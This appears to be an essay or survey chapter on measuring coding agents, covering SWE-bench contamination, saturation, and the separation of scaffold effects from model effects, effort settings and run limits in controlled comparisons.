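A scaffold can do well on Python partly because its developers built it for Python. SWE-agent's linter, for example, may not carry over to other languages. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 issues from 42 repositories in nine languages, and Multi-SWE-bench has 1,632 in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. They test whether a gain extends to other languages, but with less precision for each one. Multilingual averages 33 issues per language, so one issue moves a language's score by about three points. The combined score also depends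 on the mix of languages. Deng and colleagues found that most models did better on SWE-bench Pro's Python and Go issues than on its JavaScript and TypeScript issues.

Newer issues reduce the risk that a model has seen the answers. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) at the cloud company Nebius describe a program that continually collects Python issues from GitHub. The program works out how to install each project and checks the tests much as SWE-bench's builders did. The first benchmark had 294 issues from 169 repositories. Nebius runs each model five times in the same simple agent loop and flags a result if any of the issues are older than the model's release. SWE-bench-Live also collects new issues continually.

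Automatic collection makes this possible, but nobody checks every issue by hand. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some descriptions may not contain enough information to solve the issue, which lowers every agent's score. The batches can also be small. On the February 2026 leaderboard from SWE-rebench (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 64.4%. Each issue was worth 1.75 points, so the gap was about half an issue per run. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that SWE-rebench moved to larger, less frequent batches later in the year, starting with 110 issues from March to May.

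Comparisons over time are also difficult, because both the issues and the method change. In February SWE-rebench removed the worked example from its prompt, dropped its 80-step limit, and began to supply function names for some issues. A model that scored higher than in January could have benefited from any of these changes, or from easier issues that month.

Issues don't stay new for long either. GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March, after the February issues were created, so by SWE-rebench's rule its score of 62.8% may be contaminated. The rule is cautious, since training data usually ends some months before a model's release. But an evaluator who wants to be certain has to wait for new issues after each release.

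Scores on new issues tend to be lower. When the best published result on Verified was 80.9%, the best on SWE-rebench's February issues was 65.3%. Contamination could explain some of this difference, but so could rougher issue descriptions and a different scaffold.

### Saturation

An issue helps to rank two systems only if it is discordant, meaning that one system resolves it and the other doesn't. A set is saturated for a group of systems when few of its issues still distinguish them, usually because every system resolves nearly all of the issues.

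Liu and colleagues counted how many Verified issues were resolved by some submissions in a group and missed by others. These made up 94% of the issues across all 134 submissions, but 33% among the top ten. All ten resolved the same 285 issues and none resolved another 51, so only the remaining 164 could help rank them. The top two each resolved 396 issues, with 36 issues resolved by only one of them. The same set of issues can therefore become useless for ranking the leaders while it still works well for weaker systems.

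Claude Opus 5 fails four of the 642 issues in Pro V2, so even a perfect system could beat it by only 0.6 points. Haiku 5.5 fails 82, so its successor could gain almost 13 points. Dan and colleagues point out that a developer working on a small, cheap model can still learn a lot from V2, but they don't regard small differences between the leading systems as differences in ability.

The Hard split makes differences look larger, partly because it leaves out issues that nearly every system resolves. GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 2.0 points on V2 and by 31.4 points, or 16 issues, on Hard. The two systems are about level on the 591 V2 issues outside Hard, so both leads come largely from the same few issues. Hard is useful for finding where Gemini struggles, but its percentages shouldn't be read as if they came from hundreds of issues.

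For the Hard split, Dan and colleagues selected issues that at least two of five model families had failed to resolve, and experts then removed three of the 54 candidates. Models whose failures helped select the issues will probably look somewhat worse on Hard than they would on new issues of equal difficulty. Even Hard doesn't separate the top four systems from each other.

### Evidence of contamination

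Contamination is the presence of an issue or its fix in a model's training data. Verified's repositories are public and very popular, so some contamination is almost certain. It is much harder to find out how many points contamination adds to a model's score.

For its February analysis, OpenAI tested whether models could recall the issues directly. For each issue, GPT-5 received the description, the reference patch and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A judge model rated how much new information each response contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the code behind an Astropy issue. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the changes in a Django patch, including the line numbers, when the prompt identified the issue only by its ID.

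This kind of test can prove that a model has seen a particular fix but not that it hasn't, because a different prompt might have gotten the model to recite it. OpenAI also doesn't report how many issues had strong recall, and a model that can recite a fix might have been able to work it out anyway.

Some indirect evidence suggests that recall affects scores. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 issues that an earlier model often failed, and judged 82 of them (59.4%) extremely difficult or impossible because of faulty tests or descriptions. Claude Opus 5 now fails only 15 of the benchmark's 500 issues, so it must resolve at least 67 of those 82. The reviewers may have been too strict, or later repairs to the benchmark may have helped, but a model can also pass an unfair test by knowing what the maintainers did. For example, the hidden tests for one Django issue require a parameter called `edit_only`,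 which the description doesn't ask for. While working on this issue, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) tested ten models for prior knowledge. They gave each model the text of an issue and the name of the repository, without any code, and asked which file needed changing. The highest accuracy was 76% on Verified and 53% on issues from seven other popular repositories, including NumPy and pandas. Accuracy was still higher on Verified after they removed issues that mentioned file paths or import statements.

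Most of the 23-point gap seems to reflect familiarity with SWE-bench's repositories, which a human maintainer would also have, rather than memorised fixes. The best accuracy was still 68% on newer issues from those repositories. The difference between 76% and 68% could come from memorised fixes, but it could also arise because OpenAI's reviewers selected Verified's issues for their clear descriptions. However, the models may have seen some of the newer issues too. The test detects prior knowledge of a repository well, but it doesn't measure how much that knowledge raises the resolved rate of an agent that can search the code.

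Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring the effect on scores. They disguised Verified's repositories by rewording the issues, renaming files, classes and functions, changing the order of the code, and rewriting the code near the bug without changing what it did. They ran the models on the disguised version in mini-SWE-agent, then translated the patches back into the original names and graded them with the usual tests.

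| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |

Gemini's drop isn't comparable with the others, because Chen and colleagues ran it only on the 300 issues with the strongest signs of contamination. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issues lowered them by at most two points.

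A disguise could also make issues harder for a model that has never seen them. For example, renaming `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite` gives a worse clue to what the class does. To check for this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 SWE-rebench issues that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise added little difficulty, but a drop in the same proportion as on Verified would have been only four or five issues. The number of actions the model took is better evidence, because the disguise increased it by 76% on Verified and by only 8% on the newer issues. GPT-5.4-mini clearly relied on something familiar in Verified, although this experiment can't distinguish memory of the fixes from knowledge of the repositories.

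Liu and colleagues used a different method and found no clear sign of contamination. Older issues have had more time to spread through training data, so if contamination matters, one might expect systems to resolve them more often. For the 500 Verified issues, the correlation between the year of the fix and the share of the top ten systems that resolved the issue was -0.069 (95% confidence interval -0.148 to +0.012), where 0 means no linear relation and -1 a perfect negative one. Solve rates were slightly lower on newer issues, as one would expect if contamination mattered, but the data are also compatible with no relation.

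This result is weak evidence against contamination. The test can detect contamination only if it increases with an issue's age, and even the newest Verified issues had been public for more than a year before the leading systems of 2025 appeared. If a model had seen all 500 fixes equally often, the correlation would still be close to zero. Liu and colleagues describe age as only a proxy. Their result is a reason to doubt that old issues are much more contaminated than slightly newer ones, but it doesn't contradict the recall that OpenAI found.

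### Which comparisons contamination distorts

Contamination is most harmful when comparing models. Suppose two models would each resolve 70% of issues they had never seen. If memory adds three points to the older model's score and six to the newer one's, the newer model appears three points better even though it is no better at fixing bugs. Exposure seems to differ between models. Liang and colleagues showed models the code just before each fix and asked them to continue it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly matched at least one changed passage on 12.1% of Verified issues, and Claude 4 Opus did so on 31.6%. Some of that increase may be due to skill, since a stronger model is better at guessing a one-line change.

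Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 may show this bias. In the runs by Badertdinov and colleagues, the March 2025 version resolved 39.7% of the issues in Verified and the December 2024 version resolved 35.2%, a difference of 4.5 points. The March version's lead was 2.6 points on issues from January 2025, which fall between the two releases, and it was 0.6 points behind on issues from March and April. Contamination would produce this pattern, but the differences on the newer issues are small compared with the variation between runs, and the March version may instead have improved most on the kind of bug that Verified contains.

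Disguising the repositories can also change which model scores higher. GPT-5.4-mini leads GPT-5.1 by 2.2 points on the original Verified but trails it by 0.6 points on the disguised version. An evaluator choosing between these two models on the original score could easily pick the one that depends more on familiar code.

Two scaffolds are much safer to compare when they use the same model version. Both benefit from whatever the model has memorized, and if that adds about four points to each score, the difference between the scores doesn't change. A contaminated set can therefore still be useful for testing a new scaffold, even when the absolute scores are too high.

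Contamination doesn't cancel out when the model's memory provides the same help as the feature being tested. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, more than 80% of the additional actions in disguised repositories were spent exploring the code. On one Django issue, an agent needed 37 actions in the familiar repository and 217 in the disguised one to reach the same patch. Suppose a new search tool leads to one more resolved issue for every ten where the model doesn't know where to look. If the model is unfamiliar with all 500 issues, the tool adds 50 resolved issues, or ten points. If the model already knows the right file for 200 of them, the tool adds only 30, or six points, so contamination would make the scaffold look less useful than it is.

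Memorized fixes can also make a scaffold look better than it is. A scaffold that samples 40 patches gives the model more chances to produce a memorized fix than one that submits its first attempt, so part of its lead could disappear on unfamiliar code. If the new system also uses a new model, this effect adds to any difference in what the two models have memorized, and readers can't separate the two from the total score.

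Developers can also overfit a scaffold to a benchmark even if the model hasn't memorized any of the issues. Badertdinov and colleagues point out that many teams develop and tune their scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench, so the prompts and tools may suit its 12 repositories better than others. Running the old and new scaffolds with the same model doesn't remove this advantage. A better check is to run both on issues that were opened in other repositories after the model and scaffolds were built, and see whether the gain remains.

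## Separating the design's contribution from the model's

In late 2024 Anthropic's agent led Agentless by 10.2 points on Verified, but it also used a newer model. Guo and colleagues have since listed Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as resolving 50.8% of the issues, slightly more than the 49.0% Anthropic's agent resolved. The entries don't come from a controlled experiment, but the simplest reading is that most or all of the 10.2-point lead came from the newer model.

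### When the model and the scaffold change together

Even SWE-bench's Bash Only table can mix up the two contributions, because its entries come from different releases of mini-SWE-agent. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, paired successive leaderboard entries that used this scaffold and calculated their resolved rates on the same 250 Verified issues. Five of the 20 pairs show the problem:

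| Model | Old entry | New entry | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | release 1.7.0: 62.4% | release 2.0.0: 56.4% | -6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (high effort) | release 1.17.2: 71.6% | release 2.0.0: 76.0% | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | release 1.17.1: 58.8% | release 2.0.0: 71.2% | +12.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, then 4.5 Sonnet | release 1.0.0: 63.6% | release 1.13.3: 71.2% | +7.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, then 4.6 Opus | release 2.0.0: 76.8% | release 2.0.0: 77.6% | +0.8 |

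GPT-5 mini lost six points when the scaffold went from 1.7.0 to 2.0.0. It resolved 18 issues that it had failed before, but failed 33 that it had previously resolved. The scaffold may not account for the whole loss, because the old entry specifies medium effort and the new one gives no setting, and some of the loss could be chance. GPT-5.2 gained 4.4 points when it moved to the same release, so no single correction works for every 2.0.0 score.

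Li classifies the step from Claude 4 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet as a model upgrade, but the scaffold also moved from 1.0.0 to 1.13.3, and we can't tell from the two scores how much that helped or hurt. If the scaffold change had as large an effect as release 2.0.0 seems to have had on the two GPT models, the new Claude model could account for anywhere from about 3 to 14 points. The same doubt applies to 11 of the 12 pairs Li lists as model upgrades. The exception is the step from Claude 4.5 Opus to 4.6 Opus, where both entries used 2.0.0 and the gain was two issues out of 250.

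Both DeepSeek entries list the model as V3.2, yet the score rose by 12.4 points, more than it did for the new Claude Sonnet. The scaffold may not account for the whole gain, because the configuration also changed (the old entry is labeled "Reasoner" and the new one "high").

Readers of SWE-bench's open leaderboard often can't tell whether two submissions differ in model, scaffold or both. Liu and colleagues could use the model tags of only 61 of the 134 Verified submissions (46%). The others had no single usable tag, and even the usable tags were inconsistent, with `claude-sonnet-4` and `claude-4-sonnet` for the same model. The submissions had no separate field for the scaffold, so Liu and colleagues had to infer it from each submission's name.

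### Crossed designs, main effects and interactions

A crossed design avoids the confusion by running every scaffold with every model on the same issues. The smallest version has two scaffolds and two models. Suppose it gives these resolved rates:

| | Old model | New model | Gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold | 60% | 72% | 12 points |
| New scaffold | 66% | 74% | 8 points |
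| Gain from the new scaffold | 6 points | 2 points | |

A company that replaced both the scaffold and the model at once would see its score rise from 60% to 74% and might announce a 14-point gain for its new agent. Of those 14 points, 4 are the main effect of the scaffold, which is its average gain over the two models, (6 + 2) ÷ 2. The other 10 are the main effect of the model, which is its average gain over the two scaffolds, (12 + 8) ÷ 2.

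The interaction is the difference between the scaffold's gains with the two models, 6 - 2 = 4 points. (The model's gains in the two scaffolds differ by the same amount, 12 - 8 = 4.) If the interaction were zero, the scaffold would add the same number of points to either model, and one figure would describe its contribution. Otherwise, the scaffold's credit depends on the order of the changes. It gets 6 of the 14 points if the scaffold is upgraded first, but only 2 if the model is. The scaffold's main effect is the average of these two figures, which is a reasonable convention, but a customer who will only use the new model gains just 2 points from the scaffold.

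If the interaction is large enough, the new scaffold is better with one model and worse with the other. The scaffold's main effect could then be zero even though the choice of scaffold matters for both models.

The company needs only one more run to correct its announcement, not the full grid. Running the old scaffold with the new model would produce the 72% and show that the new scaffold adds 2 points to the model it is sold with.

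### What the leaderboard suggests

Liu and colleagues tried to rebuild such a grid from the Verified leaderboard. The submissions they could place covered 34 scaffolds and 30 models, but only 55 of the 1,020 possible combinations. In one comparison, EPAM AI/Run, a system from the software company EPAM, resolved 95 more issues than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 51 more with Claude 4 Sonnet. Its lead was 44 issues smaller with the newer model, an interaction of 8.8 percentage points.

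This interaction is present in the published scores, but it may not be a property of the two designs. EPAM submitted three results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resolved 198, 277 and 314 issues. Liu and colleagues used the average, 263, against 168 for SWE-agent. With only the earliest total, 198, EPAM's lead would be 30 issues, and the interaction would be -21 instead of +44. With only 314, the interaction would be +95. EPAM's scaffold evidently changed a great deal between submissions, so "EPAM AI/Run" is not a single fixed design that can be compared with SWE-agent.

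The model may also have differed between entries. Guo and colleagues date SWE-agent's Claude 3.5 Sonnet entry to June 2024. Among the other entries for that model in their table, most of those whose source gives a version used the October one. Some of the lead that seems to come from EPAM's scaffold could therefore come from a newer model with the same name.

The ordering reverses between models in two of the comparisons by Liu and colleagues. Agentless beat EPAM AI/Run with GPT-4o but trailed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an interaction of 75.5 issues, or 15.1 percentage points. AutoCodeRover and EPAM also switched order, with an interaction of 83 issues. These reversals again depend on the averages. Agentless resolved 254 issues with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fewer than EPAM's average of 263 but well above EPAM's weakest submission.

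For models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 78 issues, or 15.6 points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared with nine scaffolds, the gap was 29.8 points. The median gap between the best and worst model in the same scaffold was 12.0 points. These figures alone are not enough to conclude that the scaffold matters at least as much as the model.

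But a range uses only the two most extreme results, so it tends to grow with the number of scaffolds, even if the results differ only by luck. It also mixes early versions with late ones, and systems that submit their first patch with systems that choose among many. When teams submitted the same scaffold and model more than once, the results differed by a median of 5.4 points. Teams also choose and tune a scaffold for a particular model, so the stronger teams may have had better pairings of scaffold and model. Liu and colleagues describe their scaffold effects as associations rather than causes, and call for a controlled experiment with the same scaffolds and models.

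### What controlled runs find

Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, and their results at first seem hard to reconcile.

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on all 642 issues of SWE-Bench Pro V2 in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. The last two are agent loops with separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It used seven models on the 45 Verified issues that human annotators had rated hardest, and four of those models on 445 others. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose scaffolds, such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, on 350 issues in eight languages. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran four models in each of four scaffolds on 45 SWE-bench issues. Bin and colleagues' survey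 includes a smaller test of mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent and OpenHands with two versions of DeepSeek V4.

| Experiment | Issues | Scaffolds | Runs | Gap between best and worst scaffold, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | 642 | 3 | 1 | GLM-5.3: 0.9; Kimi K3: 1.7; Inkling: 7.5 |
| Liu and Han | 445 | 3 | 1 or 2 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: 1.8; Claude Opus 5.5: 2.0 (on 391 issues); Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: 4.7; Qwen3.8-27B: 9.2 |
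| Zheng and colleagues | 350 | 7 | 3 | GLM 5.1: 10.2; DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: 10.2; Qwen 3.6-flash: 24.3 |
| Bin and colleagues, SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 3 | 1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 6.7; DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 7.0 |
| Bin and colleagues, Claw-SWE-Bench Lite | 80 | 3 | 1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 17.5; DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 21.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 45 | 4 | 4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview: 5.0; Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: 11.7; MiniMax M3: 32.2; Kimi K2.7: 38.3 |

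Dan and colleagues also divided the variation among their 5,778 pass-or-fail results by source. The issue accounted for 31.7% of it, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29%, and the interaction of model and scaffold for 0.36%. The remaining 65.0% was unexplained variation from one attempt to the next.

Averaged over the three models, OpenCode resolved 95.2% of the issues and Pi 92.2%. Developers announce gains smaller than that, yet the scaffold accounts for only 0.29% of the variation, because whether a single attempt passes depends so much on the issue and on luck. The shares are more useful for comparing sources of variation. By this measure, the model mattered about nine times as much as the scaffold, and the interaction between them mattered slightly more than the scaffold's main effect. Other models would give different shares, since most of the differences in this experiment come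 from Inkling.

Liu and Han used a different baseline, rerunning the same model in the same scaffold. On the 45 hardest issues, a rerun changed the result for a median of 13% of issues. Switching to another scaffold also changed 13%, while switching to another model changed 26%. They then looked for issues that one scaffold reliably resolved and another didn't. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 issues where exactly one of a pair of scaffolds resolved the issue in each of two runs. The same scaffold resolved it both times on 5 of them, and a different one did on the other 7, about what one would expect from chance.

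On the larger set, eight of Liu and Han's twelve comparisons between two scaffolds with the same model ruled out a difference of more than five points. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points. But OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest issues, and it led in both runs. The two scaffolds were less than two points apart on the other 445 issues with that model.

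Zheng and colleagues found larger gaps and a more stable order. Hermes Agent came first and GenericAgent last with all three models. Much of the gap comes from GenericAgent, which is designed to use few tokens. Without GenericAgent and Meta-Harness, a modified version of it, the gaps shrink from 10.2 to 4.4 points for GLM 5.1, from 10.2 to 5.6 for DeepSeek, and from 24.3 to 10.3 for Qwen. The scaffold still matters, but the largest gap, 24.3 points, is mostly due to one unusual design working poorly with a weak model.

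In the test by Bin and colleagues, the choice of issues mattered more than the choice of model. SWE-agent had the highest score throughout, but its lead over mini-SWE-agent was about 3 points on SWE-bench Lite and about 17 to 21 on the smaller set, which consists mostly of issues in languages other than Python. OpenHands scored higher than mini-SWE-agent on the smaller set and lower on Lite. These results are some evidence that current models still benefit from purpose-built commands, but a gap of 17 issues in single runs on 80 is a weak basis for a general rule.

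In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, changing the scaffold reversed the models' ranking. MiniMax M3 beat DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview 62.8% to 32.2% in OpenCode, but lost 30.6% to 36.1% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The interaction, meaning the change in the gap between the two models, is about 36 points. An evaluator who tested both models only in Codex would have picked DeepSeek, which scored about half as high as MiniMax in OpenCode.

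### Why the gaps differ so much

The largest gaps often come from a poor connection between the parts of a system. Zheng and colleagues measured this with OpenClaw and GLM 5.1. In a minimal setup, the model had to write out its patch as text. It resolved only 19.3% of the issues, because the grader could not apply 69.1% of its patches, which had faults such as wrong line numbers. In the full setup, the model edited the files and a program exported the patch. Fewer than 1.5% of the patches then failed to apply, and the resolved rate rose to 71.2%. Of the patches that did apply in the minimal setup, about 62% passed, so the model had been fixing many bugs but writing patches that could not be applied. Another scaffold compared with the minimal setup could have scored up to 52 percentage points higher because of a difference in file handling.

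Zhang and colleagues recorded how often each system finished normally and delivered something the grader could use. Kimi K2.7 did so 17.6 percentage points less often in Codex, and 14.4 points more often in OpenCode, than expected from the averages for the model and for each scaffold. It resolved 10.6% of issues in Codex and 48.9% in OpenCode. The difference in completion rates accounts for part of this gap, and better error handling might recover many of the issues lost this way without changing how the agent looks for bugs. Completion explains less of the variation for MiniMax M3, whose completion rates were all within 3.5 points of expectation even though its resolved rates differed by 32 points.

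OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B also has a mechanical explanation, at least in part. When a response reached the maximum length, Claude Code asked the model to continue and OpenCode did not. Of OpenCode's attempts on the 445 issues, 34 ended at this limit, and all but one of those failed. Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the 73 issues where this had happened in any OpenCode attempt. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, or about six or seven more issues per run. That would raise OpenCode's score on the 445 issues by roughly 1.5 percentage points, so the limit probably doesn't explain the whole deficit of 8 to 9 points, and the improvement could be due to chance.

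The scaffold can matter a lot when the context window is short. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two configurations of one scaffold on 169 Verified issues, limiting each attempt to eight minutes and a context window of 20,480 tokens (pieces of words). The standard configuration kept the whole conversation. The other shortened old tool outputs as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The standard configuration resolved 43 issues and the other resolved 72, a gain of 17 percentage points. The second configuration also helped three other models without retuning. The paper reports that the two configurations performed similarly on Verified and Pro when the window was wide.

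*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) supports this explanation. It kept the agent loop fixed and varied context management, planning and the available actions across 176 matched settings, with four models on Verified and a set of terminal tasks. Context management helped more as the context window shrank, and most of its benefit came from keeping attempts from running out of context. The models in the Pro V2 experiment had a million tokens of context, so a context manager had few such failures to prevent.

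Running out of context doesn't always lower the score, though, because very long attempts are often going badly anyway. mini-SWE-agent never shortens its history, and with Qwen3.8-27B it overflowed the context window on 11 of the 45 hardest issues. The other two scaffolds also failed most of those issues.

Near-ceiling scores explain some of the small gaps. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 resolve at least 96% of Pro V2 in almost every scaffold, so one scaffold can hardly score much higher than another. But the gaps can also be small when scores are lower. GLM-5.3 resolved 43, 44 and 44 of the 51 issues in the Hard split. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored about 82% to 84% on Liu and Han's larger set, where Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 3.2 points between any two scaffolds.

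The evidence is mixed for another popular idea, that weaker models need more help from the scaffold. Inkling and Qwen 3.6-flash fit this idea, with the lowest scores and the largest gaps in their experiments. But among the four models on Liu and Han's larger set, the weakest, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had a smaller gap than the stronger Qwen3.8-27B. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7 reached the highest scores in their best scaffold and also had by far the largest gaps. A weak model may well need more support, but a strong one can also fail badly in a scaffold whose tool format or error messages it handles poorly.

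Co-tuning, where developers adjust a scaffold to a model or train a model in a particular scaffold, is harder to test. If it mattered a great deal for the large commercial models, a company's own scaffold should have a clear lead with that company's model. Claude Code was only about two points ahead with Claude Opus 5.5, and was not ahead on the 45 hardest issues. DeepSeek's own scaffold finished in the middle of the range with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Liu and Han's test. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Claw-SWE-Bench, it finished 5.2 points behind Hermes Agent.

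Narrower training can make a model much more dependent on its scaffold. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on the work records of one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another. EPAM's three results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest that a team can also gain a lot by continuing to tune its scaffold for one model, although the model version, the number of attempts and luck may have contributed.

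The controlled experiments also cover a narrower range of designs than the leaderboard. They mostly compare agent loops that make one attempt at an issue, while the leaderboard also includes fixed pipelines, selectors and systems that generate dozens of patches. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent may be more alike in what they let a model do than SWE-agent and Agentless were in 2024. The small gaps are good evidence that swapping one mature agent loop for another usually gains little when the model is capable, the context is large and the connection works, but they don't show that scaffold design in general has stopped mattering.

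### The ablation a design paper owes

Suppose researchers add a code-search tool and a context manager to mini-SWE-agent and report 60% on Verified with GPT-5 mini. Whether this is an improvement depends on the baseline. The new design looks 2.4 points worse than the release 1.7.0 entry, which scored 62.4% on Li's 250 issues, but 3.6 points better than the release 2.0.0 entry, which scored 56.4%. The researchers should therefore run the baseline themselves, using the release they built on, the same dated model version and the same effort setting, instead of copying a score from a leaderboard.

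The baseline also needs as much tuning as the new design. If researchers revise the new design's prompt twenty times after looking at its failures but leave the baseline's prompt alone, part of the gain comes from the revisions. The Meta-Harness entry in Claw-SWE-Bench is an extreme case. An automatic process rewrote GenericAgent using feedback from the same 350 issues later used to score it. The rewritten version scored 2.8 to 6.6 points higher than the original, and Zheng and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair win over the other scaffolds. Tuning should use different issues from the ones used for scoring.

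To find out what caused a gain, researchers have to change one component at a time. Lewis's better configuration both shortened old outputs and responded to stalled work, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed to the 17-point gain. To test the imaginary search tool and context manager, researchers need at least four versions of the scaffold: the baseline, the baseline with each addition alone, and the baseline with both. This is another two-by-two design, and its components can also interact. For example, the search tool might help only if the context manager clears away its long outputs.

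Removing components from the finished system is cheaper but can mislead. Liu and Han took the file-editing tools out of Claude Code, and separately took out the shell. Each time, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one issue of its normal results on the 45 hardest issues. The model can presumably edit files through the shell when the editing tools are missing, and get by with the other tools when the shell is missing, so these results don't show that it needs neither. *Beyond the Model* (2026) instead adds components to mini-SWE-agent one by one and then tests them all together, using code-generation tasks rather than GitHub issues. Overall, it finds that the effect of scaffold design is neither uniform nor monotonic, so adding components doesn't reliably improve results.

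Finally, the researchers should repeat the comparison with a second model, preferably from another company and without retuning the design for it. Four versions of the scaffold and two models require eight runs before any repeats. If the search tool adds four points to both models' scores, that is decent evidence that it is a better design. If it adds six points to one score and takes two from the other, the researchers should report that it helps the first model and hurts the second, even though the average gain is still two points.

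## Fixing budgets, machines and access

Runs of the same model in the same scaffold can still differ in their limits, their machines and what the agent can look up. If the baseline stopped after one hour and the new design could work for four, some of the gain may come from the extra time. These settings have to match before anyone can credit the design with the difference.

### Reasoning effort

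Models can't always be set to the same effort label. GLM-5.2, for example, offers only "none", "high" and "max". Even when the labels match, the settings may not be equivalent, because developers implement effort in different ways.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at several effort settings in mini-SWE-agent on 44 SWE-Bench Pro issues. In a version where agents could not look up the published fixes, Inkling resolved 25.0% of issues at low effort and 54.5% at max, while DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 54.5% to 72.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.1% at both low and xhigh, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 56.8% to 50.0%. Each issue is worth 2.3 percentage points and each setting was run only once, so Sonnet's loss of three issues could easily be luck, though Inkling's gain of 13 is probably not. More effort usually helps, but the gain varies too much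 between models to correct afterwards for a comparison made at different effort settings.

A difference in effort normally shows up in the token counts and the number of model calls. On the issues that GPT-5.6 Sol resolved at every setting, it averaged 14.7 calls at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh, and the cost per issue rose from $0.27 to $1.24. (These figures come from the original version of the benchmark.)

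The logs can also show that a setting never reached the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a provider that did not receive the effort setting for the open model GPT-OSS, so all three levels performed the same on a set of science questions. The interface used to call the model can also affect scores. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports that using its Responses API instead of an older interface improves results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%.

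### Limits on turns, tokens and time

Naming the scaffold doesn't tell readers its limits. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, used mini-SWE-agent to run 36 open-weight models on Verified. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) used it to study code reuse, and Dan and colleagues used it for part of their SWE-Bench Pro V2 results. With Sun and colleagues, that makes four sets of limits for one scaffold:

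| Study | Model calls or commands | Cost | Time per command | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | no limit | no limit | 30 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Zhou and colleagues | 250 | – | – | 2 hours |
| Sun and colleagues | 250 | $5 | 60 seconds | – |
| *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* | 120 | $5 | 120 seconds | 40 minutes |

A dash means that the paper's list of settings doesn't include the item. A test suite that needs 90 seconds would finish in the code-reuse study, but the agents in the studies by Dan and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues would have to run it in parts or in the background.

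A step limit can also favor one scaffold over another. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B averaged 93 and 85 steps on two sets of coding tasks when run in SWE-agent, but 51 and 52 in mini-SWE-agent. A limit of 75 steps would therefore stop many more SWE-agent attempts. After SWE-agent's own tests first passed, further work corrected 24 failing patches and broke 3 correct ones. Stopping at that first pass would have saved 59.9% of the cost but lowered the resolved rate by 5.4 points.

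How much work a dollar limit allows depends on prices as well as on the agent's behavior. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran Kimi K3 on five Verified issues, with many versions of each issue's description. A typical attempt cost about $0.12 at low effort and $0.56 at max. A 50-cent cap would hardly affect attempts at low effort but would cut off many at max. If the provider halved its prices, the same cap would allow roughly twice as much work, and the score could rise with no change to the system.

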